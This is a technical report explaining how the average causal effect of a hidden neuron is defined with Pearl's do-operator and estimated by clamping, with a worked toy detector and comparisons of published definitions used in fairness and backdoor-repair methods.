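# The average causal effect of a neuron: its definition with the do-operator and its estimation by clamping

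## A classifier as a causal model, and what do(y = γ) means

The average causal effect of a hidden neuron measures how strongly one internal number of a neural network influences its output. An experimenter forces that number to a chosen value, runs the network on many inputs and compares the average output with a reference. The definition comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from correlations. Researchers use the measure mostly to find the neurons responsible for a particular fault. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) ranked neurons by it and then adjusted the weights of the top tenth to make predictions fairer or to remove a backdoor (a secret trigger that an attacker has trained into the network).

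To state the definition properly one first has to treat a trained classifier as a causal model. This takes surprisingly little work.

### Neurons, layers and scores

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A neural network classifier takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It computes a second list from the first, a third from the second, and so on up to the output. Each list is a layer, and each number in a layer between the input and the output is a hidden neuron, also called a hidden unit.

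The network computes a typical neuron's value in two steps. It multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so a neuron's value changes only when the input does.

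The last layer gives a score for each class. The raw score, or logit, can be any real number, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1, which people usually read as a probability. A detector is a classifier whose output indicates whether an input belongs to a class of interest, such as malware or faked speech.

Notation varies between papers, and most write y for the output. In this report, y is the hidden neuron under study, γ is the value that an experimenter forces on it, and M is the output measure, the number whose change the experimenter records. M can be a class probability, a logit, or something like a detection rate. Formulas from other papers are converted to this notation below.

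The following toy detector has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score, and it is small enough to check with a pocket calculator:

y1 = ReLU(x1)

y2 = ReLU(x2)

M = sigmoid(2·y1 + y2 − 2)

Four test samples go with it. A natural run, which is a run with nothing forced, gives these values:

| Sample | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 | Score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
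| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.953 |

For D the sum is 2·2 + 1 − 2 = 3, and sigmoid(3) = 0.953. The mean of the four natural scores is 0.518. B and C get the same score even though all of B's evidence is in y1, which has the larger weight, and all of C's is in y2.

### The network as a structural causal model

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of modern causal inference, describes causal systems with structural causal models. Such a model has one equation for each of the variables it explains (the endogenous variables). The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes, called its "parents", and possibly of a cause outside the model. The outside causes (the exogenous variables) have a probability distribution instead of equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics used in research on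 the insides of neural networks, writes the general equation as V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i is the set of parents of V_i and U_i is its outside cause. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal graph.

The equals sign in these equations works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. The equation y1 = ReLU(x1) means that x1 determines y1. Setting y1 directly to another value would not change x1.

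A feedforward network, in which computation runs from input to output without loops, already has this form. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state this as a proposition in *Neural Network Attributions*. The proof is short. Each neuron is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, and the input neurons are functions of outside noise, which is all the definition requires. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted the effects of input features, so they then eliminated the hidden neurons by substituting each equation into the next. Sun and colleagues kept the hidden neurons in the model and studied them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write a small ReLU network the same way, with one equation per neuron.

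A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so its causal graph would contain cycles, and a cyclic model may not define a unique distribution over its variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this by unfolding the network over time, so that each time step has its own copy of every neuron.

In the toy detector, the outside cause is which of the four samples comes up, each with probability 1/4, and nothing else is random. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the same point about a three-stage feedforward network, where fixing the input and the intervention also fixes all the activations and the output. Every probability or average for a hidden neuron therefore comes from the random draw of the input.

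*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs. Two teams with identical copies of a malware detector therefore have different causal models if one tests on office documents and the other on phone apps. They can report different effects for the same neuron and both be correct.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which just reproduces the architecture. Testing whether y can influence M is therefore rarely worthwhile. However, the architecture does not show how large the influence is, or whether it raises or lowers the score on typical inputs.

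### Forcing a neuron to a value

Pearl's notation do(y = γ) stands for a specific edit to the model: delete the equation for y, write y = γ in its place, and leave all the other equations and the distribution of outside causes alone. Under do(y1 = 0) the toy detector becomes

y1 = 0

y2 = ReLU(x2)

M = sigmoid(2·y1 + y2 − 2)

In the graph, do(y1 = γ) removes the arrow from x1 to y1 and keeps the arrow from y1 to M. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare this to surgery on the incoming edges. In software, it corresponds to clamping, which overwrites the neuron's value with γ during the forward pass, so that later layers compute from γ.

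Neurons in earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer keep their natural values, because y does not occur in their equations. Later neurons are still computed from their own equations. The input no longer affects the output through y, but it still does through any other routes. In the toy detector x1 has no other route, so samples A and B, which differ only in x1, get the same score once y1 is set to 0. A real network would usually have many other routes.

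The interventional distribution of M is what comes out when inputs arrive exactly as before and the edited network processes them. The four samples give:

| Sample | Natural score | Score under do(y1 = 0) | Score under do(y1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| D | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.252 | 0.653 |

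Under do(y1 = 0), M equals 0.119 with probability 1/2, 0.269 with probability 1/4 and 0.500 with probability 1/4. The average of this distribution is the interventional mean, E[M | do(y1 = 0)] = 0.252. Sun and colleagues compute it the same way for real networks, sampling inputs from their distribution while holding the hidden neuron at the chosen value. The average causal effect is the interventional mean minus a reference value.

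The mean under do(y1 = 0) also depends on the input distribution. If sample C appeared in the table twice as often as each of the others, the mean would be 0.301 instead of 0.252, with the same weights.

Setting a variable to a constant is a hard intervention. It is a special case of a soft intervention, which replaces the variable's equation with another that may still depend on the variable's causes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a variable X that takes values from 0 to 9 and a variable Y that is true when X is greater than 5. Fixing Y to "true" is a hard intervention and removes the arrow from X to Y. Making Y true when X is at most 5 is a soft intervention, because Y still depends on X, although the relationship is reversed.

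In Asiaee's examples for networks, setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing a group of neurons with an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) is a soft one. In the toy detector, a soft intervention might halve the first neuron, giving y1 = 0.5·ReLU(x1). The mean score then falls from 0.518 to 0.405, but y1 still differs from sample to sample, so one cannot attribute the result to any particular value of y1. The average causal effect uses hard interventions, which set the neuron to the same value γ for every input.

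In activation patching, a popular technique, researchers copy a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another. The neuron is held constant within each patched run, so Geiger and colleagues count the swap as a hard intervention. But the constant varies with the input it was copied from, so an average over many patched runs is not the same quantity as E[M | do(y = γ)] for one fixed γ.

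### Seeing against doing

Suppose an analyst has no access to the toy detector, only a log of its natural runs. She wants to know what y1 does to the score. The obvious move is to sort the samples by their value of y1 and compare the averages. This is conditioning, and it gives E[M | y1 = 0], the mean score among samples that happen to have y1 = 0. The expression differs from E[M | do(y1 = 0)] by two letters and a pair of brackets, but the numbers disagree:

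| Value of y1 | Mean score of the samples that have it naturally | Mean score when all four samples get it by force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 (A and C) | 0.252 |
| 1 | 0.500 (B alone) | 0.653 |
| Difference | 0.190 | 0.401 |

From the log, the analyst would estimate that raising y1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.190 to the score. Actually raising it adds 0.401, so the analyst would miss more than half of the neuron's influence.

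The analyst's two groups differ in y2 as well as y1. The samples with y1 = 0 are A and C, whose y2 values are 0 and 2, an average of 1. The only sample with y1 = 1 is B, whose y2 is 0. Since y2 also raises the score, B's lower y2 hides part of y1's effect. Clamping uses all four samples at both settings of y1, so the y2 values are 0, 0, 2 and 1 each time and only y1 differs.

Neither neuron causes the other. They vary together because they have a common cause, which is the draw of the sample. Drawing B, for example, sets both x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. A confounder can be easy to miss. The linear correlation between y1 and y2 over the four samples is only about −0.09, so an analyst who checked it might well have concluded that confounding was not a problem.

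Confounding is more of a concern in real networks, where neurons in the same layer typically depend on many of the same inputs and the inputs are themselves related. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example of neighbouring pixels, which share causes in the scene that produced the image but do not cause one another. They also warn that regression has the same problem. Fitting the output to a set of features estimates a conditional expectation, and the coefficients have a causal meaning only if the analyst has controlled for all the confounding variables.

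Conditioning on y1 = 0 gives the same answer as do(y1 = 0) if x1 and x2 are independent in the data, because the samples with y1 = 0 then have the same mix of y2 values as the other samples. The answers also agree if M depends only on y1. I would not count on either condition in a trained classifier with thousands of neurons.

### Why nobody has to adjust for confounders

In medicine the analyst with the log is the normal case. Sun and colleagues describe a study of a drug in which age affects a patient's general health, the decision to prescribe and the chance of recovery. Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. The standard remedy is adjustment: compare treated and untreated patients of the same age, then average over the ages in the population. With T for treatment and R for recovery,

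E[R | do(T = t)] = Σ_a P(age = a) · E[R | T = t, age = a]

This works only if the researchers have measured every confounder that matters and each age group contains both treated and untreated patients. The second condition fails in the example because the drug is too risky for anyone over 70, and collecting more data on treated patients cannot supply the missing term for that age group.

Pearl's do-calculus (1995) addresses the general problem of finding an intervention's effect from observational data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* describes it as three rules for replacing formulas that contain the do-operator with ordinary conditional probabilities, depending on the shape of the causal graph. If no sequence of these rules removes the do-operator, observational data alone cannot determine the effect. Economists face a similar difficulty because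 they can rarely set interest rates at random.

The toy log runs into the same wall as the drug study. To adjust for y2, the analyst needs the average score of samples with y1 = 0 and y2 = 1, and there are none. An experimenter with access to the network just runs sample D with y1 clamped to 0 and reads off 0.269. The confounding in the data has not gone away, but it no longer matters, because clamping cuts the arrow through which the shared cause reached y1. (The convenience has a price: this pair of values never occurs in the natural runs, which raises the question of how much the result says about ordinary behaviour.)

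*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, says the situation with neural networks is "almost the opposite" of that in most real-world causal analysis. Researchers know the causal model down to the individual parameter, can read all the variables at once and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. Geiger and colleagues draw the same contrast with weather, brains and economies. An experimenter can also run the same input with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. For example, sample D scores 0.953 naturally and 0.269 with y1 set to 0, and both scores are observed directly.

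To force a single input feature while sampling the others as usual, Chattopadhyay and colleagues have to assume that the features do not cause one another. This assumption can fail. In medical data, for example, a change in a patient's weight should also change their blood pressure. Forcing a hidden neuron does not require this assumption, because the network's equations list everything the neuron affects inside the network.

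The remaining error is ordinary sampling error, because the interventional mean is an average over the whole distribution of inputs and an experimenter runs only some of them. Asiaee therefore recommends stating the input distribution and the intervention explicitly and reporting a confidence interval, as for any other average.

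## Defining the average causal effect of a hidden neuron

In a drug trial the treatment usually has two settings, because a patient either gets the drug or does not. The average causal effect of such an on/off variable is the difference between two interventional means. For a hidden neuron y that could only be 0 or 1, it would be

ACE = E[M | do(y = 1)] − E[M | do(y = 0)]

Chattopadhyay et al. and Sun et al. both start from this formula, then change it because most neurons can take any value in a range.

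### From two settings to a curve

A ReLU neuron can output 0, 0.3 or 17, and no two of these values are the obvious pair to compare. The interventional mean therefore becomes a function of the clamped value. Call it m(γ):

m(γ) = E[M | do(y = γ)]

For neuron y1 of the toy detector, m(0) = 0.252, m(1) = 0.653 and m(2) = 0.924. These are average scores, not effects. An effect is a change, so it needs something to change from, and that is the job of the reference value r:

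ACE(γ) = m(γ) − r

The size of the effect depends heavily on r. Here is the effect of setting y1 to 1 in the toy detector, with three plausible references:

| Reference value | r | Effect at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score under do(y1 = 0) | 0.252 | +0.401 |
| Natural mean (nothing clamped) | 0.518 | +0.135 |
| Average of m(0), m(1) and m(2) | 0.610 | +0.043 |

All three numbers are correct. Raising neuron y1 from 0 to 1 on every input adds 0.401 to the average score. Fixing it at 1 in an otherwise normal detector adds only 0.135, because y1 was already 1 or 2 on some samples. The +0.043 means only that setting y1 to 1 gives a slightly higher average score than the average setting does.

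Changing r moves a neuron's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The rise from γ = 1 to γ = 2 is 0.271 under every reference in the table.

### The published definitions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who clamp input features, average m over the feature's range. They assume that whoever intervenes is equally likely to pick any value between a lowest and a highest one:

r = average of m(γ′) for γ′ drawn uniformly from [low, high]

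They say an ideal reference would be a point on the decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. They avoid a fixed point such as zero because attributions would then depend on an arbitrary choice of origin. Suppose an engineer adds 5 to a neuron's output and adjusts the constants in the next layer to compensate. The network still computes the same function, but clamping the neuron to 0 now does what clamping it to −5 did before. The range average is unaffected because the range also shifts by 5. If a neuron has no influence, m is flat, so r equals m everywhere and the effect is zero at every γ, as it should be.

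One extreme value in the data used to find the range of y1 can flip the sign of the effect. If the range ran to 3 instead of 2, with the same four test samples, the average over 0, 1, 2 and 3 would be 0.704, and the effect at γ = 1 would change from +0.043 to −0.051.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow a chosen point γ* as the reference, so that r = m(γ*). *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) and *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) both use this option. With γ = 1 and γ* = 0, the definition reduces to the binary formula.

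The range average extends easily to hidden neurons. *Contrastive ACE* (2021), which is about classifiers that have to work on data from new sources, applies it to feature neurons that feed the final part of a classifier. Those neurons are hidden in the whole network, but they are inputs to its final part.

Sun and colleagues use a simpler definition in CARE, their 2022 repair method. They take M to be a measure of the network's fault, such as its unfairness, and define a hidden neuron's causal attribution as m(γ), without subtracting anything. They denote it ACE, but it is an interventional mean, so a neuron with no influence gets the natural mean instead of zero.

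A later method called SODA does use a reference. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, look for backdoors that respond to a natural feature, as when an attacker has labelled green cars as frogs in the training data. Their measure is the absolute difference between the natural mean of a class's activation and its mean after an intervention:

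|E[M] − E[M | do(y = a·y + b)]|

In their experiments a and b are both 1, so the intervention adds 1 to each sample's own neuron value. This is a soft intervention, so strictly speaking it does not measure the effect of any particular γ. In the toy detector, adding 1 to y1 on every sample raises the mean score from 0.518 to 0.814, a difference of 0.296.

The SODA paper describes CARE's quantity as an average over many clamped values, but the CARE paper defines it with a single value. The two papers share three authors, so SODA's later description may well reflect what the software did. When reproducing CARE, it is safer to check the code than to rely on the formula.

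In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) quote the definition with the range average subtracted, but score each neuron by the range average itself, which they take over evenly spaced clamped values between the neuron's observed minimum and maximum. They dropped the subtraction because they wanted one number per neuron, and subtracting the range average from m(γ) before averaging over the same range would give every neuron a score of zero.

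The table applies these definitions to the same neuron, with M as the toy detector's score:

| Definition | Quantity | Value for y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | m(γ) minus the range average of m | +0.043 at γ = 1 |
| Reddy and colleagues | m(γ) − m(γ*) | +0.401 at γ = 1, γ* = 0 |
| CARE | m(γ) | 0.653 at γ = 1 |
| SODA | Absolute difference between the natural mean and the mean after y → a·y + b | 0.296 with a = b = 1 |
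| Zhang and Sun | Range average of m | 0.610 |

*Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) uses the name "average causal effect" (ACE) for a more distantly related quantity, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outputs under two interventions. An ACE value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

### When the reference changes a ranking

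Most users of the measure want a ranking of neurons more than the values themselves. CARE doesn't subtract the natural mean, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The natural mean is the same for every neuron in the network, so subtracting it would lower all the values equally. Subtracting a reference that differs between neurons can change the ranking.

To see this in the toy detector, add a third neuron y3 whose output goes nowhere. Clamping it has no effect, so its interventional mean is 0.518 at every γ. With all three neurons clamped to 1 in turn:

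| Neuron | m(1) | Minus natural mean | Minus average over 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.653 | +0.135 | +0.043 |
| y2 | 0.555 | +0.037 | −0.003 |
| y3 (idle) | 0.518 | 0 | 0 |

The neurons rank y1, y2, y3 in the first two columns, but y2 drops below the idle neuron in the last. y2 still clearly matters, since its mean score climbs from 0.405 at γ = 0 to 0.716 at γ = 2. Its curve is nearly straight, so its score in the middle of the range is close to the range average, and its effect there is near zero. When the reference is a range average, a near-zero effect at one γ is little evidence about a neuron's influence, and one should look at the effect over the whole range before dismissing the neuron.

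A signed ranking can also put a neuron with no effect first. At γ = 0, the interventional means are 0.252 for y1, 0.405 for y2 and 0.518 for y3, so ranking them from highest to lowest puts y3 first, although it has no effect. Subtracting the natural mean gives −0.266, −0.113 and 0, respectively, which leaves y3 first. Taking absolute values, as SODA does, puts y1 first and y3 last.

Absolute values are enough for finding which neurons matter, but repairing a fault also requires the sign of the effect. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) computes an average causal effect for entire layers of a neural controller by adding small random offsets to a layer's weights and measuring the change in the controller's tracking error. A negative effect means the intervention reduced the error, so the method updates the layer with the lowest value. Absolute values would not show whether the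 intervention reduced or increased the error.

### Choosing the output measure

The choice of M can matter as much as the choice of reference. For a detector, the obvious candidates are the probability, the logit and the final decision.

In the toy detector, the logit is 2·y1 + y2 − 2. Raising y1 by 1 adds exactly 2 to the logit on every sample, so the mean logit goes from −1.25 to 0.75 to 2.75 as γ goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The mean probability rises by 0.401 in the first step but only 0.271 in the second, because the sigmoid flattens as its output approaches 1. The change in the logit is the neuron's contribution to the sum, while the change in probability shows how much that contribution affects the output given the other terms.

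Clamping a neuron can affect the mean probability without affecting the mean logit. For example, clamping y1 to its own mean, 0.75, leaves the mean logit at its natural 0.25 but raises the mean probability from 0.518 to 0.549.

The effect on a detector's decisions depends on its threshold. Suppose the detector flags every input that scores at least 0.6. Without intervention, it flags only sample D, so the natural share is 0.25. Under do(y1 = 0), do(y1 = 1) and do(y1 = 2), the shares are 0, 0.5 and 1, so setting y1 to 1 has an effect of +0.25 relative to the natural share. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, the natural share is still 0.25, but no sample reaches 0.9 under do(y1 = 1), so the effect is −0.25. The clamp raises the low scores and lowers D's score from 0.953 to 0.731, and the threshold determines which of these changes alter the flagged share. An operator of a malware detector would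 care about the flagged share, so it may be the right measure, but the result should include the threshold.

With more than two classes, the logit of a single class can be misleading. The model picks the class with the highest logit, so a neuron that raises all logits equally changes no decision. Using the difference between two logits avoids this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of language models, uses the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. It divides the drop in this margin by the margin in the natural run. A result of 1 means the intervention removed the model's preference for the correct answer, and a result above 1 means it reversed that preference. The study does not count exact ties as reversals, which matters because the 16-bit number format it uses often produces ties.

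*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures the average drop in the answer's log-probability when one internal coordinate is set to 0. A drop in log-probability depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Both studies subtract the clamped value from the natural one, which is the reverse of the sign convention for ACE(γ), so a positive number means that the component supported the answer.

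Asiaee considers a normalised score for patching experiments, in which the experimenter damages a prompt and then restores some components to their undamaged values. The score is the improvement over the damaged run divided by the gap between the clean and damaged runs, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Bounded scores make it easier to compute guaranteed confidence intervals. However, setting negative results to 0 gives a component whose restoration makes things worse the same score as one whose restoration does nothing.

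Researchers who are trying to fix a fault build M from the fault. CARE has a separate measure for each of its three repair tasks:

- For fairness, M is the absolute difference between the scores of two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute such as gender.
- For backdoors, M is the score of the class that the attacker wants.
- For violations of a safety property, M is the score of the desirable class.

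High values are bad for fairness and backdoors but good for safety, so the suspicious neurons are at opposite ends of the ranking.

Zhang and Sun use scores defined only for a whole set of samples, such as the statistical parity difference, which is the gap between two groups in the share of members who get the favourable prediction. Each clamped value gives one score for the entire set rather than an average over inputs, so the notation E[M | do(y = γ)] fits only loosely. Zhang and Sun average these scores over the neuron's range and count the neuron as responsible if the average exceeds the natural score.

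The average can hide a large effect at a single clamped value. Suppose that in the toy detector A and B belong to one group, C and D belong to the other, and being flagged at the 0.6 threshold is the favourable outcome. The natural gap is 0.5, since the detector flags half of the second group and nobody in the first. With y1 clamped to 0, 1 and 2, the gap is 0, 1 and 0. The average, 0.333, is below 0.5, so y1 would not count as responsible for the unfairness, even though clamping it to 1 doubles the gap. The gap is 0 at γ = 0 because the detector flags nobody, and 0 at γ = 2 because it flags everybody, so in both cases it treats the groups equally but is not useful as a detector.

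### The average and the individual samples

When M does exist for each input, every sample has its own individual causal effect, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues define as the output with the neuron clamped minus the output in the natural run. For do(y1 = 1) the effects are:

| Sample | Natural score | Score under do(y1 = 1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.381 |
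| B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.881 | +0.381 |
| D | 0.953 | 0.731 | −0.222 |
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.653 | +0.135 |

The mean of the individual effects equals the average causal effect when that effect is measured against the natural mean. This generally doesn't hold for other references, so the average effect that Chattopadhyay and colleagues define is not the average of their individual effects.

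The average of +0.135 is not typical of any sample here. D's effect is negative because its y1 was naturally 2, so the clamp lowers it. Taking the absolute value of each effect before averaging gives 0.246, nearly twice as much. SODA averages first and then takes the absolute value, so rises and falls on different samples can cancel. An analyst who wants to know how strongly a clamp disturbs the network should take the absolute values before averaging.

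A neuron's effect can also be averaged over a group of samples. Sun and colleagues list two such averages among the alternatives to the average causal effect. The conditional average treatment effect is the average within a chosen subgroup. SODA in effect computes this kind of average, since it measures each neuron's influence separately on the clean samples of each class. The effect of treatment on the treated compares a group's actual outcomes with those it would have had under another treatment. In the toy detector, for example, y1 is naturally 0 for samples A and C, and setting it to 1 would raise their mean score from 0.310 to 0.690, an effect of +0.381. For a detector with a rare failure, an average over the affected inputs is usually more informative than one over all inputs, because the many unaffected inputs dilute the effect in the overall average.

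### Total, direct and indirect effects

Clamping a neuron and letting all later layers recompute gives its total effect on the output, through every route. A researcher may want to know how much of that effect passes through a particular set Z of later neurons. Reddy and colleagues give definitions for input features, and the formulas also work for hidden neurons. Z(γ) denotes the values that Z takes when y is clamped to γ, and γ* denotes the reference setting.

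Direct effect = E[M | do(y = γ, Z = Z(γ*))] − E[M | do(y = γ*, Z = Z(γ*))]

Indirect effect = E[M | do(y = γ*, Z = Z(γ))] − E[M | do(y = γ*, Z = Z(γ*))]

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes y and holds Z at its reference values. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter holds y at its reference value and sets Z to the values it would take if y had changed.

In an ordinary network, input features do not feed one another, so Reddy and colleagues had to add connections between the inputs to give them indirect effects through other features. Hidden neurons don't need added connections because they already feed later neurons. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the choice of Z. In a strictly layered network, a neuron several layers before the output affects it only through the next layer, so its direct effect is zero when Z is that whole layer.

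A small change to the toy detector gives y1 two routes. Let a later neuron copy it, and let the output use both:

z = ReLU(y1)

M = sigmoid(y1 + z + y2 − 2)

Since y1 is never negative, z equals y1 and every score is the same as before. The total effect of moving y1 from 0 to 1 is still 0.401. The direct effect, with z frozen at 0, is 0.190, and the indirect effect through z is also 0.190.

These add up to about 0.38, not 0.401. Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but with their formulas this holds only if the two routes do not interact. Here they interact through the sigmoid, because adding 1 to the logit has a larger effect, on average, when the other route has already added 1. Measuring the indirect effect with y held at γ instead of γ* gives 0.211, which makes the sum correct. The effects also add up if M is the logit, since each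 route then contributes exactly 1 and the total is 2.

### The curve as a partial dependence function

The curve m(γ) closely resembles the partial dependence function from statistics, which shows how a model's prediction depends on one feature, averaged over the others. *Causality Learning* (2020) defines it as the expectation of f(x_S, x_C) over x_C, where x_S is the feature of interest and x_C are the remaining ones. To estimate it at a given value, the analyst sets the feature to that value in every row of a dataset, runs the model and averages the predictions.

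To apply this to a hidden neuron, cut the network at the neuron's layer. Let h be the other neurons in that layer and g the function that the later layers compute, so that M = g(y, h). Clamping y leaves h at its natural values, so

E[M | do(y = γ)] = E_h[g(γ, h)]

which is exactly the partial dependence of g on y, with the layer's natural activations as the dataset. The curve for a single sample is what statisticians call an individual conditional expectation, abbreviated ICE. (Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same three letters for the individual causal effect, which is this curve minus the sample's natural output.)

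Two conditions have to hold. First, h has to contain everything that reaches the output without going through y, including any values that skip the layer. Second, nothing in h may depend on y. The second condition fails if the analyst treats neurons from several layers as one list of features. In the two-route detector, a partial dependence plot over y1, y2 and z varies y1 but leaves z, which depends on y1, at its natural values. Its curve rises by 0.190 between γ = 0 and γ = 1, whereas the interventional mean rises by 0.401.

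Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove the general version of this: partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, with all the other features held at their observed values. Their example shows how far this can be from the total effect. Parental income P raises school funding F, and graduates' starting salary S depends on both:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

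With funding held fixed, a higher P lowers the salary because of the −P² term. If funding responds to P, the average salary is 2P³ − P², which rises with P once P is above 1/3. A plot of the direct effect alone would suggest that higher parental income always lowers the salary.

*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) lists useful properties of partial dependence for models that satisfy the conditions. If the output is the sum of a part that depends only on the feature and a part that depends only on the other features, partial dependence recovers the first part up to an additive constant. The toy detector's logit is such a sum, and its curve, 2γ − 1.25, recovers the term 2·y1 up to a constant. If the output is a product of two such parts, partial dependence recovers the first part up to a constant factor. Plots based on conditioning have neither property.

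The same paper notes that partial dependence shows causal effects in the outside world only if the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. Roughly, they must block every route by which a common cause could link the feature to the outcome, and the feature must not influence any of them. An analyst studying patients or schools has to argue from knowledge of the subject that the criterion holds. For a hidden neuron and the network's own output, the two conditions on h guarantee that it holds, and we can check both from the architecture.

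## Estimating the effect by clamping the neuron on test samples

An experimenter with a copy of the network can estimate the interventional mean by running whole test samples through it, setting the neuron to the chosen value in each run, and averaging the outputs.

### The algorithm

```
for each test sample i:
    run the network with nothing clamped
    store the values of every layer
    store the natural output measure M_nat[i]

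for each hidden neuron y:
    for each clamped value γ:
        for each test sample i:
            load the stored values of y's layer
            overwrite y with γ
            recompute the later layers only
            store the output measure M[i]
        m(γ) = average of M[i] over the samples
    ACE(γ) = m(γ) − r, for each γ
```

Computing the reference value r takes no extra runs if r is the natural mean, the mean at one of the clamped values, or the average over all the clamped values.

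For sample D of the toy detector, the natural run stores y1 = 2 and y2 = 1. To apply do(y1 = 0), the program replaces the 2 with 0 and leaves y2 alone. The logit becomes 2·0 + 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a score of 0.269. To apply do(y1 = 1), it starts again from the stored values and replaces the 2 with 1, so the logit is 1 and the score is 0.731. The same steps on all four samples give:

| Sample | Stored y1, y2 | Logit, y1 = 0 | Score, y1 = 0 | Logit, y1 = 1 | Score, y1 = 1 | Difference in score |
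|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| B | 1, 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| C | 0, 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| D | 2, 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| Mean | | −1.25 | 0.252 | 0.75 | 0.653 | 0.401 |

Zhang and Sun print pseudocode for computing one neuron's range average. The loop empties its list of results at the start of every round, so the code as written returns only the score at the last value.

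Clamping the neuron to its own stored value on each sample is a useful check on any implementation. The scores should match those from the natural run up to rounding error. If they don't, the code is probably overwriting the wrong number, or something in the network is random.

### Implementation choices that change the answer

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that affect the outcome of such interventions but that researchers often leave unstated: the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. Some other choices appear only in the code.

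An experimenter can clamp a ReLU neuron's weighted sum, before the activation function, or its output, after it. Clamping either to 1 has the same effect, but the results differ for negative values. In the toy detector, if the experimenter clamps the sum of y1 to −1, the ReLU turns it into 0 and the mean score is 0.252, as under do(y1 = 0). Clamping the output to −1, a value the neuron can never produce, gives a mean score of 0.051. The choice also matters when clamping to the mean. If a neuron's sum is −3 on one input and 1 on another, the mean sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, but the mean output is 0.5. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, replaces the values after the activation function, which matches this report's definition of y as the number that the neuron passes on.

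A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, and a 28 × 28 channel contains 784 neurons in the strict sense. Clamping one of them usually does little, because its neighbours carry similar information. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) treat a channel as one node, so the first layer of their small digit classifier has six nodes. They intervene on the weights leaving a node instead of its value. Setting all of those weights to zero has the same effect on later layers as clamping the whole channel to 0. Clamping a channel to a nonzero constant changes its level and also erases its spatial pattern, so the result combines the effects of both changes.

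A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes every neuron once per token, so a neuron can be clamped at one token or at all of them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* scales a neuron down or sets it to zero at every position, which measures its effect wherever it acts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaces the activations at one token position and one layer at a time to find where in the text the model stores its confidence. A null result from a single position is weak evidence that the neuron has no effect, since the same information may reach the output through other positions.

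**Evaluation mode.** Dropout and batch normalisation both interfere with the estimate if the network is in training mode. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, so two runs on the same input differ even without a clamp. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron using its mean and spread over the current batch. If the neuron has the value γ on every sample in the batch, subtracting the batch mean gives 0 whatever γ is, so the measured difference in effect between any two clamped values is exactly zero. Evaluation mode avoids both problems by switching dropout off and normalising with averages stored during training.

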